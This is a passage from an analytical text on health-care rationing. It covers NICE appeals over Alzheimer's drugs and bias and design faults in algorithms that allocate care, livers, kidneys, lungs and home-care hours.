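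In all these cases the judges asked whether the company had a proper chance to respond. They did not ask whether a year of life with dementia is worth what NICE thought, which judicial review doesn't let them decide. Pfizer came closest to challenging the objective itself in the Viagra case, when it argued that only the government could take a drug's total cost into account. The trial judge rejected this and held that the committee had to consider cost.

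Daniels and Sabin were therefore right about the limits of courts, but Syrett makes the better case about their purpose. The main problem is the time and money needed to go to court. Eisai's case took about eighteen months from the guidance to the Court of Appeal's ruling. A drug company can spend that time and money on a product that might earn it millions. Few others can, though the campaigners who challenged ministers' power over the threshold in 2026 did go to court. In the cases on spending limits described here, every challenger was a company that wanted the health service to pay for more of its drug.

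### The appeals of January 2026

An appeal within NICE is quicker, and it is also open to patient groups and professional bodies that took part in the appraisal. An appellant can argue that NICE acted unfairly or exceeded its powers, or that its recommendation is unreasonable in light of the evidence. The appeal panel can't approve a drug. If it upholds a complaint, it normally sends the decision back to the committee that made it.

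Eisai appealed again in January 2026, this time over a newer Alzheimer's drug, lecanemab, and Eli Lilly appealed the next day over a similar one, donanemab. Both drugs slow the disease slightly. NICE had rejected them for a third time in June 2025, judging the benefits too small to justify the cost. The same five people heard both appeals: a chair, a non-executive director of NICE, and representatives of industry, the health service and the public. Their decisions are in NICE's *Advice on lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026) and its *Advice on donanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (2026).

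| Complaint | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time to check the NHS's infusion costs | Upheld | Upheld |
| Poor measurement of carers' quality of life | Upheld | Upheld |
| No chance to answer criticism of long-term data | Not considered | Upheld |
| Failure to consider the cost of unpaid care | Not considered | Upheld |
| Poor reasons for rejecting the company's infusion costs | Dismissed | Dismissed |
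| Unproven harms, such as "false hope", listed against the drug | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Other complaints | Three dismissed | One dismissed |

The companies won six of the fourteen points. Two appeals about similar drugs, before the same panel, can't establish how often appeals succeed in general, but they show what kinds of complaint can succeed.

The dispute over infusion costs closely resembled the one in 2008. Patients receive donanemab through a drip every four weeks. Lilly put the cost of each infusion at £207, the price of a simple chemotherapy infusion. NHS England's final figure was £432, a difference of about £2,900 a year for each patient. Both companies wanted to know how NHS England had reached its figure, and they received a document explaining it four working days before the committee's third meeting. Lilly later paid specialists to check the billing codes, which took 58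 hours. Lilly said the specialists had found unsuitable codes and inflation counted twice.

NICE's staff argued that the document only explained an estimate everyone had already seen. At Eisai's hearing they added that lecanemab would not have been cost-effective on either side's figure. The panel replied that the committee had been undecided before it received the document and reached a decision afterwards. It also held that the difficulty of moving a meeting did not outweigh fairness. The Court of Appeal had told NICE almost the same thing in Eisai's earlier case. The right Eisai won in 2008 covered the model, but this dispute was about a number that went into the model. That number came from another organisation, which NICE could not compel to explain it any sooner.

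### When an appeal reaches the values

The complaint about carers went further, because it concerned what the QALY measures. The committee had used the EQ-5D, NICE's standard questionnaire, to estimate how much carers suffer as the disease progresses. In Lilly's appraisal, this gave carers a utility of 0.80 when the patient's dementia was mild and 0.76 when it was severe, and about 38% of carers reported full health at both stages. A fall of 0.04 is very hard to believe, because by the severe stage a patient may be incontinent, paranoid or unable to hold a conversation.

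The committee knew that the figure might be too low, so it counted 1.8 carers for each patient. A drug that kept someone in the mild stage for a year, when they would otherwise have been in the severe stage, would then earn

$$1.8 \times (0.80 - 0.76) = 0.072 \text{ QALYs}$$

for its effect on carers. Lilly preferred a study in which people valued written descriptions of carers' lives, which put the fall at about 30%. Starting from 0.80, that would be 0.24 for a single carer, more than three times as much.

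The panel called it "illogical" to keep using a questionnaire that the committee knew to be inadequate, and said that multiplying the result by 1.8 had not solved the problem. The committee did have a serious argument for caution. A standard questionnaire lets NICE compare dementia with asthma or cancer. If companies can replace it whenever they dislike the result, they will switch only when that favours their drug, and patients with other diseases will lose out. This justifies demanding strong evidence before switching, but it doesn't make the 0.04 figure any more credible.

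The panel's reasoning also had a weak point. Lilly had complained that the committee distinguished, without explanation, between carers' "health-related quality of life" and their quality of life in general, which includes having time to oneself. The panel dismissed this complaint because it was "tolerably clear" that the health-related part meant whatever the EQ-5D questionnaire measures. On that definition, the EQ-5D can be faulted for missing depression or anxiety, which it asks about, but not for leaving out a carer's lost free time. Lilly's expert argued that it was insensitive to depression and anxiety. But the panel never separated the two problems, so the committee had to reconsider carers' utilities without knowing which effects on carers' lives it was allowed to count.

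Unpaid care raised a similar question about what the objective should cover. Lilly said it made up half the total cost of dementia care, nearly £21 billion a year. NICE's staff thought the committee could count only care that the NHS or social services would otherwise have provided, unless ministers directed it to count more. The panel held that NICE's manual allowed a separate analysis with wider costs, and that the committee should at least have considered one, even if it then gave the result no weight.

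This may well be the right answer for dementia. But families also provide unpaid care after strokes and for disabled children, and a committee that counts this care for one disease but not another changes the priority it gives each. An appeal panel considers only the case before it. Nobody at either hearing spoke for those other families, or for the organisations that had written in support of refusing the drugs, support that NICE's staff described as very unusual. Eisai and Lilly each brought a team of five that included a professor and the same lawyer.

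### After the appeals

The committee met for a fourth time on 8 July 2026, thirteen months after the rejection. By the end of July, Eisai had accepted the committee's assumptions as the basis for price talks with NHS England, but Lilly had not (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer’s drugs*, 2026). Neither drug was available for routine NHS use on 22 September (pharmaphorum, *UK needs 'clearer path for dementia diagnosis and treatment'*, 2026).

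That was still the position in early November, when David Cameron, the former prime minister, joined 48 dementia specialists and former health ministers in calling for a dedicated dementia drugs fund. BriefTea's *David Cameron Demands NHS Ends Dementia Drug Block* summarises The Telegraph's report. If the new fund followed the model of the Cancer Drugs Fund, which Cameron's government set up, the companies would no longer need to win the argument about carers or infusion costs, and patients with other diseases would have no hearing where they could object.

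### Asking citizens directly

NICE also tried asking the public about questions of value before a dispute arose over a particular drug. In 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of thirty people, recruited to reflect the population of England and Wales but excluding anyone who worked for the NHS or the drug industry. Members heard from experts over several days, questioned them, debated among themselves and wrote a report. Their topics included whether a patient's age should matter, whether very rare diseases deserved special treatment, and whether the NHS should follow the rule of rescue.

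Unlike courts and appeal panels, a council like this doesn't require anyone to show that NICE broke a rule, or a company to pay for the hearing. Its members had no drug to sell, and could consider the patients who would lose out as well as those who would gain. NICE drew on the council's reports for *Social Value Judgements*, a statement of principles first published in 2005 and revised in 2008. The statement was meant to save NICE's committees from having to work out their ethics afresh for each drug.

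But the council only advised. In 2006 a majority of its members supported some form of the rule of rescue, and NICE declined to adopt it, for the good reason that the rule favours patients who can be identified over those who can't. Still, NICE had asked a representative group to deliberate on a moral question and then overruled its answer. In 2008 the council said that the severity of an illness should count, but NICE didn't introduce a general severity weight until 2022.

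NICE no longer convenes the council. It holds occasional public dialogues on particular questions, such as the one on severity in 2025, and has replaced *Social Value Judgements* with a shorter set of principles. These dialogues are easier to match to upcoming decisions. But NICE chooses when to hold them and what to ask, so they are also easier to skip, and nobody held one before ministers raised the threshold.

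### Revision on a timetable

NICE's regular reviews of its methods have changed more of its value parameters than any court or appeal has. It issued new editions of its main methods guide in 2008, 2013 and 2022, and has since moved to modular updates, which revise one part at a time. The 2022 edition introduced the severity modifier, and a 2026 module added the new value set.

The main advantage of these reviews is that NICE can test a change on past decisions before making it. When it relaxed the rules for dying patients in 2009, others had to work out afterwards what everyone else had lost as a result. Before adopting the new value set, however, NICE published a study showing which kinds of treatment would do worse under it, so patients with eczema, for example, could learn that their treatments would be affected without hiring a lawyer.

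Publishing the estimated harm did not prevent it, though, because NICE went ahead anyway. An impact estimate shows people what to object to, but NICE still has to act on their objections. People also need the resources to check the estimate. The drug industry's trade body did its own analysis, which most patient charities could not have done.

The reviews were also slow, with nine years between the 2013 and 2022 editions. Modular updates should be faster. NICE adopted the new value set only four and a half months after opening its consultation on it, though the work behind it had taken years. But the modules interact, so until NICE revises its severity weights, it is using weights designed for a value set it has replaced.

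And the reviews left the threshold alone. Even the 2022 edition, seven years after the York estimate, did not change it.

### Do committees follow the published rules?

All these procedures are based on the assumption that the published rules determine the decisions. Helen Dakin and colleagues tested that assumption in *The Influence of Cost-Effectiveness and Other Factors on NICE Decisions* (2015), using every decision NICE had published by the end of 2011. They fitted a statistical model to see which features of a treatment and its patients predicted a refusal.

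Cost per QALY alone predicted 82% of NICE's decisions correctly, and few other factors made a detectable difference. NICE approved most treatments, so always predicting approval would also have been right more often than not. The fit was still much closer than in Oregon in 1991, where commissioners reordered much of the list by hand.

A treatment had a 25% chance of refusal at £27,000 per QALY, 50% at £40,000 and 75% at £52,000. The 50% point was a third above the top of NICE's published range at the time, which was £20,000 to £30,000. Part of the gap comes from the end-of-life rule, which allowed up to £50,000 in the last three years of the data. Dakin and colleagues suggest that committees may also have been weighing things that are hard to quantify.

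In those years, public debate was about whether £30,000 was too high or too low, though committees often exceeded it. A company could learn from its own negotiations roughly how far above that figure they would go. Patients whose services lost the money had no such experience, and the published range would have led them to underestimate what the NHS was giving up.

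## Where do the same failures appear in algorithms that already allocate care?

NICE's committees could exceed their published limit when a case seemed to deserve it. Software applies its programmed objective to every patient on file, and often nobody compares one patient's result with another's. Four such systems have drawn enough scrutiny for outsiders to work out what went wrong: an American score used to pick patients for extra support, the British scheme for offering donated livers, the American formula for kidney function, and an Arkansas formula for hours of home care.

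The argument between Hadorn and Eddy over Oregon's first list suggests a way to sort the faults. If people would still reject the allocations even with perfect data and code that worked exactly as intended, the fault is in the objective, and more data won't fix it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* draws a similar line between "label bias", where developers train a model to predict the wrong thing, and "modeling bias", where the problem is how the model reaches its prediction. Its example of modeling bias is a stroke model that relied on colon cancer screening and sinusitis, which have nothing to do with strokes but are common in the records of people who see doctors often.

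### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the organisers use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these products. By industry estimates, software of this type was then used to score about 200 million people a year.

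The researchers obtained the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically referred patients with scores in the top 3% to its programme and asked family doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function than white patients with the same score. So a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same priority, although the software did not use race.

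This happened because the algorithm's developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year. It predicted them about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care over that year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of doctors, and doctors' prejudices. The fault was in the objective, because even a perfect forecast of spending would have reproduced the whole gap.

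Spending was an understandable choice, because insurers already record it and the programmes exist partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also compared the ten most widely used products by how well they predicted cost. However, the programmes save money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on things like home care. A hospital that cared only about its budget should therefore have looked for patients with high *avoidable* costs.

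Obermeyer's team trained three new models on the same data to see how much the choice mattered. The middle columns of this table give the share of each total that belongs to the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
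| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital could justify moving from the first row to the second on financial grounds alone, and the share of Black patients would rise by half. Moving to the third row involves a trade-off. The patients selected by the third model have 41% more illness in total than those selected by the first, but account for 27% less spending. The hospital therefore has to decide whether its programme exists to help sick people, which the third model suits better, or to cut bills.

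Doctors did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Picking the people with the most predicted illness within those score bands would have raised their share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested keeping the data and training method but predicting a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The paper also estimates that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. None of the retrained models came near that figure, which comes from a simulation in which the researchers swapped healthier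 white patients for sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off.

The new label replaced a poor proxy for need, but the software still ranks patients by need on the assumption that the neediest will benefit most from the programmes. NICE wouldn't accept that assumption for a drug, because it counts only what the drug adds to current care. Someone with seven illnesses may already have an excellent team of doctors, or may be too ill for a nurse's phone calls to make much difference.

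Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer hoped to put the change into a later version. The paper did not name the product, and eight big insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Five years later, according to the 2024 audit *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, researchers still had not agreed on a quantitative method for routinely testing whether a model in use would widen health disparities.

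The 2024 audit also cites studies in which predictions of intensive-care deaths, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks were less accurate for poorer patients. Better data on poorer patients might reduce these prediction errors, but it would not have improved the spending score.

### Five years of life from a liver

In Britain, NHS Blood and Transplant runs organ donation. Since March 2018 its software has offered livers from donors who died from a brain injury to named patients anywhere in the country. The service chose to put first the patients who would gain the most extra life from a new liver (benefit). According to British Liver Trust, a charity, it also considered putting first the sickest patients (need) or those who would live longest with the new liver (utility).

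A working group of doctors and statisticians designed the scheme, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*. They had some evidence for choosing the benefit model. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports a simulation of all three objectives, in which that model reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life. The result for years of life is not very surprising, since the model ranks patients by the years they would gain.

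The software predicts how long each patient would live with and without the liver on offer and calculates the difference, but it counts only the first five years. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint submission from seven patient groups, explains that the limit was set because longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began, and that it underestimates the benefit to younger people. PSC (primary sclerosing cholangitis) is a liver disease that usually appears in early adulthood.

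To see why the limit matters, suppose we know exactly how long two patients would live:

$$\text{benefit} = \min(T_{\text{with}},\, H) - \min(T_{\text{without}},\, H)$$

$T$ is how many years the patient would live, with or without the transplant, and $H$ is the horizon, the last year that counts. (The real score uses probabilities of survival, but the cap has the same effect.) One patient is 30 and would live two years without a transplant and 35 years with one. The other is 65 and would live nine months without a transplant and twelve years with one.

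| Horizon | Benefit to the 30-year-old | Benefit to the 65-year-old | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3 years | 4.25 years | 65-year-old |
| 10 years | 8 years | 9.25 years | 65-year-old |
| 20 years | 18 years | 11.25 years | 30-year-old |
| No limit | 33 years | 11.25 years | 30-year-old |

With a five-year horizon, thirty of the younger patient's years with the new liver are not counted. The two patients swap places in the ranking once the horizon passes about thirteen years. The cap works like an extreme form of discounting, in which the first five years count in full and later years not at all. NICE's far gentler discount rate of 3.5%, applied without a cap, would credit the younger patient with about 18 years and the older one with about 9.

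It might still be right to treat the 65-year-old first, because he has nine months to live without a transplant, while the 30-year-old has two years in which another liver may become available. But that argument is based on need, and the service had considered allocating livers by need and chosen a different objective.

The patient groups quoted a 2024 modelling study that used records from the Edinburgh transplant unit. The study compared the software's predictions for younger and older patients whose liver disease was equally severe on the standard British, European and American measures. The median figures are in days (five years is 1,826 days).

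| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

Doctors only list people they expect to live at least five years after a transplant, so almost everyone who gets a liver lives through most of that time and the middle row hardly varies. Nearly all the difference in the scores comes from the top row. The service had wanted a mixture of need and utility, but the cap removed most of the utility and left an unusual measure of need in which old age counts for a great deal. Some older patients could have been offered a liver before they were ill enough to join the waiting list, while many younger ones had to become severely ill first.

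The data may also be at fault. To predict survival without a transplant, statisticians need records of patients who haven't had one, and a recipient's records are useful for this only up to the day of the operation. The modelling study warned that biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate. If older patients would really live longer than 263 days without a transplant, better data would reduce their lead, but the score would still not count the 30-year-old's sixth year.

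Attia, Rowe and colleagues had complained of "implausible algorithm output" in a letter to The Lancet in 2023. Much earlier, the scheme's own monitoring committee had been concerned about the number of livers offered to patients with liver cancer, as NHS Blood and Transplant records in *Updating Transplant Benefit Score Parameter Estimates*. PSC Support says the service later adjusted the software to address this.

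The official defence is that the scheme achieved its purpose. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. Those are real gains, and the Edinburgh study also found that the scheme reduced short-term deaths on the list and evened out death rates between age groups.

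The longer record is less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports what happened to patients in the year after they joined the waiting list. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% died or became too ill for a transplant. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted part of the period, and the supply of livers also changes, so the scheme may not have caused the worse years. But even a low average would not show whether the right people were getting the livers.

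The score also ignores quality of life. PSC Support's submission describes one patient whose itching made sleep almost impossible and another who had planned suicide after a couple of years on the list. Such suffering doesn't change the lifespans the software predicts, so it doesn't affect the score. Some such patients go into a separate queue, which the software orders by waiting time. About one liver in ten, chosen at random, goes to this queue. That share is a value parameter, because raising it to a fifth would shorten the wait for people with unbearable itching and lengthen it for people with cirrhosis.

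Some problems came from the software and the statistical model rather than the objective. When the service updated its kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019, it accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver software that altered how many patients appeared on the list for each organ. Staff removed the change eight days later. Statisticians also got odd results when they tried to update the model, which dated from 2014. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score* traces these results to the choice of baseline year. The service's advisers agreed on a different baseline in spring 2021, and new estimates went into use in October 2022. In May 2023 the service set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero, even though it was statistically significant.

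The five-year horizon remained after all these fixes. The service began a full review, and draft recommendations went to patients in September 2025. *NLOS*, the response from the charity PSC Support, quotes them in some detail. The recommendations would replace the benefit score with one based on need, which would include quality of life if someone can develop a good enough measure. Age could no longer enter the score as an unadjusted variable. Patients would get an appeals process and a calculator to see their own scores. If the service adopts all this, it will change its objective as well as its calculations, and move to the approach that most countries use.

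PSC Support welcomed the draft but was angry about the delay, because the service had still not made some adjustments it had agreed to more than five years earlier. The charity also wants to keep the separate arrangement for livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. These livers accounted for about a quarter of transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years. Doctors at each centre choose who gets them, and some have used them for patients left waiting under the national score.

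Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe, who will help to build the new score, signed the 2023 letter to The Lancet criticising the old one.

### A multiplier for race

A liver goes to the patient who scores highest for it, but American kidney patients also build up waiting time. Adults can start building it up once their kidneys filter less than 20 millilitres of blood a minute, adjusted for body size. Doctors usually estimate this rate from a blood test, age and sex rather than measure it directly, and for years the estimate also depended on whether the patient was Black.

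Two widely used equations included a race term, as *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* explains. The 2009 equation multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159. A Black patient and a white patient of the same age and sex, with identical blood tests, might both have an estimate of 17.5 before any adjustment. The white patient is already building up waiting time. The Black patient's adjusted estimate is 17.5 × 1.159 = 20.3, so that patient's waiting time has not started. It starts when the unadjusted figure drops below 17.3. If both patients lose two points a year, the Black patient starts building up waiting time about sixteen months after the white patient.

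The multiplier came from population studies, and researchers offered muscle mass as one explanation for the difference. Even if the average was right, the equation applied the multiplier to every Black patient, regardless of their muscle mass. The kidney equations and the spending score both put Black patients at a disadvantage, but only the kidney equations used race, so a rule against race in formulas would have missed the spending score.

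This was mainly a measurement error. Hardly anyone objected to starting the clock at 20, and if doctors had measured each patient's kidney function directly, every patient's clock would have started at the same level of illness. So the problem was easier to fix than the one in the liver scheme, at least for new patients. Two professional bodies set up a task force in 2020, and researchers released an equation that left out race in September 2021. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, the national transplant network told hospitals in June 2022 to use race-neutral estimates for everyone joining the list.

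That rule did not help Black patients already on the list, whose waiting time had been counted from too late a date. Whether to compensate them was a question of fairness that could not be settled by an equation for estimating kidney function. The network decided to restore the lost time and required transplant centres to recalculate these patients' waiting times.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed up 274 eligible patients at one centre in April 2024:

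| What had happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| Lacked the necessary laboratory records | 104 |
| Had already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had come off the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 gained a median of 1.7 years and a mean of 2.7, and one gained 21. Together they regained 298.5 years that they had lost because of one multiplier at one hospital.

Nearly half the patients who were still waiting got no extra waiting time, because a centre can backdate a patient's start date only if it can find an old blood test that would have qualified. Someone who saw a kidney specialist early probably has such a test, but someone who first saw a specialist when they needed dialysis may not. The patients who missed out were more likely to have recent results taken during dialysis. The spending score went wrong because people who get less care have less spending on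 record. The kidney remedy seems to have failed many people for a similar reason, since less care also means fewer laboratory results on file.

Giving back waiting time also doesn't produce more kidneys, so each year the network restores to one patient moves that patient ahead of others who had done nothing wrong either. Those others had been ahead only because of the multiplier, which is a good reason to restore the time. But it is a reason about justice between patients, much like the one Auckland's designers gave for their own ethnic weights.

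### Hours of care by formula

Until 2016, nurses working for Arkansas's Department of Human Services decided how many hours of help at home to give a disabled person on Medicaid. Then the department merged two programmes into one called ARChoices and replaced the nurses' discretion with a formula. About 8,800 people depended on the programme, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

The formula used a system called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorts people by their answers in an assessment, on the idea that people in the same group need similar amounts of care. This can make decisions more consistent, which is useful because two nurses may treat the same person differently. But somebody still has to choose how many hours each group gets, and if those numbers are too low, everyone gets too little care, even if they are sorted correctly.

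According to Judge Marshall's order, Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, sued the department in federal court after it reduced their approved care. In January 2017 seven people sued in a state court. They claimed that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43% and left them without enough care, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A cut of that size would leave someone who had eight hours of help a day with about four and a half. A judge temporarily barred the department from using the formula to reduce the seven people's hours, and the state's Supreme Court upheld that order later that year.

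The litigation also exposed mistakes in the code. The Verge reported in 2018 that a contractor had installed a version of the formula that ignored problems caused by diabetes, and that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, Ledgerwood's condition, in a way that mostly lowered people's hours. The department had every reason to fix these errors, but doing so would not have changed the number of hours for each group or the rule that a nurse could not add more for someone the formula suited badly. Oregon's commissioners had moved treatments by hand when their formula gave a silly answer, but Arkansas had given up this kind of manual correction.

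In the court's final ruling, on 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen held that the Arkansas Department of Human Services had not given proper notice when it adopted the formula. The ruling did not concern the code or the hours. By the department's own account, the notice had not mentioned the specific nature and significance of the change. A disabled person who read it might not have realised there was anything to object to. Griffen barred the department from using the formula until it had adopted the rules properly.

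The department said the ban left it with no way to enrol people or carry out regular assessments, partly because of federal guidance. At one point 870 applications were waiting, and 1,360 people were overdue or due for their annual assessment. An agency that had kept its old method in reserve could have gone back to it.

The department had lost in court because it told the public too little. Officials soon proposed an emergency rule authorising the same formula, and a legislative committee approved it within the week (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care*, 2018). State law allows emergency rules without public notice when there is "an imminent peril to the public". Griffen held the department in contempt for "willful defiance" of his order. The state's Supreme Court overturned that finding by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette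 reported, because it held that an emergency rule was a proper way to adopt the formula.

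## Can an allocation system learn its weights by asking people?

Software could infer the numbers an allocation system uses from people's answers to structured questions, a method economists call preference elicitation. The interviews behind NICE's value sets are one form of it. Someone in Arkansas instead chose directly how many hours of care each group would get, and a British working group decided to count only five years of life from a new liver.

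### From choices to scores

The simplest kind of question offers two patients and one organ. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, explain the arithmetic with three imaginary patients. For each pair, 100 people say who should get the kidney. A beats B by 63 votes to 37, A beats C by 72 to 28, and B beats C by 58 to 42. The Bradley–Terry model gives each patient a score $p$ and assumes that

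$$P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

If A's score is 1, the best-fitting scores are 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C. These scores predict 64, 71 and 59 votes. The fit isn't perfect because only two scores can be adjusted to match three results.

The scores measure how widely people agree, not how much they care. Suppose 99 people in 100 would choose a patient who will live ten years and a month over one who will live ten years. The first patient's score would be 99 times the second's, though everyone might think the extra month trivial.

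Freedman and colleagues applied the method to kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Software looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. The researchers wanted to use the public's answers to decide which patients to match when several sets tied for the most transplants.

The researchers first asked 100 people online which attributes a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Age came up most (80 for, 10 against), followed by health-related behaviour (53 for, 5 against) and general health (44 for, 9 against). The question had offered age as an example, which probably raised its count. Another 289 people then judged all 28 pairs of eight imaginary patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major illness.

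A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1. Past skin cancer lowered the score to 0.236, and heavy drinking lowered it to 0.103. A 70-year-old who drank heavily and had had skin cancer scored 0.003. NICE refuses to penalise patients who may have brought an illness on themselves, so a body with its principles would have had to discard the penalty for heavy drinking. Anyone who asks the public for weights should decide beforehand which answers they would use.

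The matching software first found the largest possible number of transplants, then used the scores to choose among the sets of swaps that reached that number. It therefore never passed over two low-scoring patients to save one high-scoring patient. This limit was sensible because nobody in the survey had weighed one patient against two. Taken literally, the scores make one patient with the highest score worth 361 patients with the lowest.

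In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match whether or not the scores were used. With the scores, patients of the top type found a match nearly twice as often as those of the bottom type. Nearly all the change was among patients in hard-to-match pairs, such as those with blood group O. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made hardly any difference, so a simple ranking would have worked about as well for breaking ties. Freedman and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and advised against using their weights in a real exchange.

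### Reasons that don't fit a score

Three of the five researchers behind that study later co-wrote *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer et al., 2025), which questions the earlier study's assumptions. The 2025 team interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney and asked them to explain their choices.

Ten of the 20 people interviewed used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. Someone might ignore age up to 60, for example, and give it a lot of weight after that. A formula that deducts the same amount for every year of age can't represent this view. Four people changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements.

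Twenty interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, but they distinguish two problems that a survey would record as the same inconsistency. Some people answer carelessly, and much of that noise cancels out with enough respondents. Others change their answer because they have thought about it, and then averaging their early and late answers is worse than using the late ones alone. Keswani and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people gave unstable answers when judging the same scenario at different times.

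### Weights for lungs

The US national transplant network (OPTN) has used a survey to help set the weights in a score that decides who is offered a lung. Its old rules sorted patients into 36 classes, largely by distance from the donor. A very urgent patient 251 nautical miles away could rank behind a much less urgent one 249 miles away. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, worked out the weights these rules implied. For adult donors, proximity accounted for 81% of the weight and medical priority for 10%.

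OPTN designed a composite allocation score to replace the rules. The score rates each patient from 0 to 100% on nine attributes, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. To help choose the weights, OPTN ran an exercise in 2020 using the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare attributes instead of patients. For example, someone might say that urgency matters twice as much as being a child and four times as much as distance, and that being a child matters twice as much as distance. Those answers give weights in the ratio 4:2:1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. If the answers conflict, the method uses the weights that fit them best.

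The exercise was open to patients, professionals and the public, and 196 people took part. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reported the results to OPTN's board:

| Attribute | Weight in the exercise | Weight adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | About 25% | 25% |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | About 25% | 25% |
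| Biology that makes a match hard to find (blood group, antibodies, height) | About 40% | 15% (5% each) |
| Being under 18 | 20% | 20% |
| Having donated an organ in the past | About 12% | 5% |
| Short distance and easy travel | 10% | 10% |

The middle column adds up to 132%. The figures may come from different groups of respondents, or the 40% for biology may be wrong. If the other five figures are right, only 8% is left for biology. So the committee either cut the public's weight for biology by more than half or nearly doubled it, and it isn't clear from the briefing which.

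The committee said it lowered the weight for past donors because they very rarely need a lung and a higher weight for them would mean a lower one for something else. This argument is weak, because shrinking all the other weights in proportion would leave all other patients in the same order.

Committee members also took the exercise. According to OPTN (2020), they had seen how the community ranked the attributes, and they met to discuss their differences before taking it again.

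The respondents could not have known what effect their weights would have, because the simulations came later. Under the old rules, the model predicted 435 deaths on the waiting list. Giving equal weight to survival before and after a transplant, as most respondents wanted, reduced the predicted deaths to 260. Giving survival on the list twice as much weight as survival after a transplant reduced them to 231. The committee chose equal weights because they produced the best overall survival in the simulation, but the simulation had a serious fault.

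### Half a point out of five

The new score came into use on 9 March 2023. Patients with blood group O can normally receive lungs only from group O donors, who are about half of all donors, while group O lungs can go to anyone. The score was supposed to make up for this with as many as 5 points out of 100. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, sets out the scale that converted blood groups into points. If $x$ is the share of donors whose blood group rules them out for the patient, the formula was

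$$\text{points} = 5 \times \frac{100^{x} - 1}{99}$$

For group O, $x$ is 0.5002, which gives 0.455 points. The committee had used the same steep curve for blood group, antibodies and height, to reserve most of the points for patients who can accept hardly any donors. But blood group never rules out more than about half of donors, so no patient could get a tenth of the 5 points.

This exposes a problem with asking people how important an attribute is. A weight of 5% for blood group has no definite effect until someone decides how many of the 5 points a group O patient will get. Respondents compared the names of attributes without seeing the scales, and the choice of scale could change the effect of a weight elevenfold.

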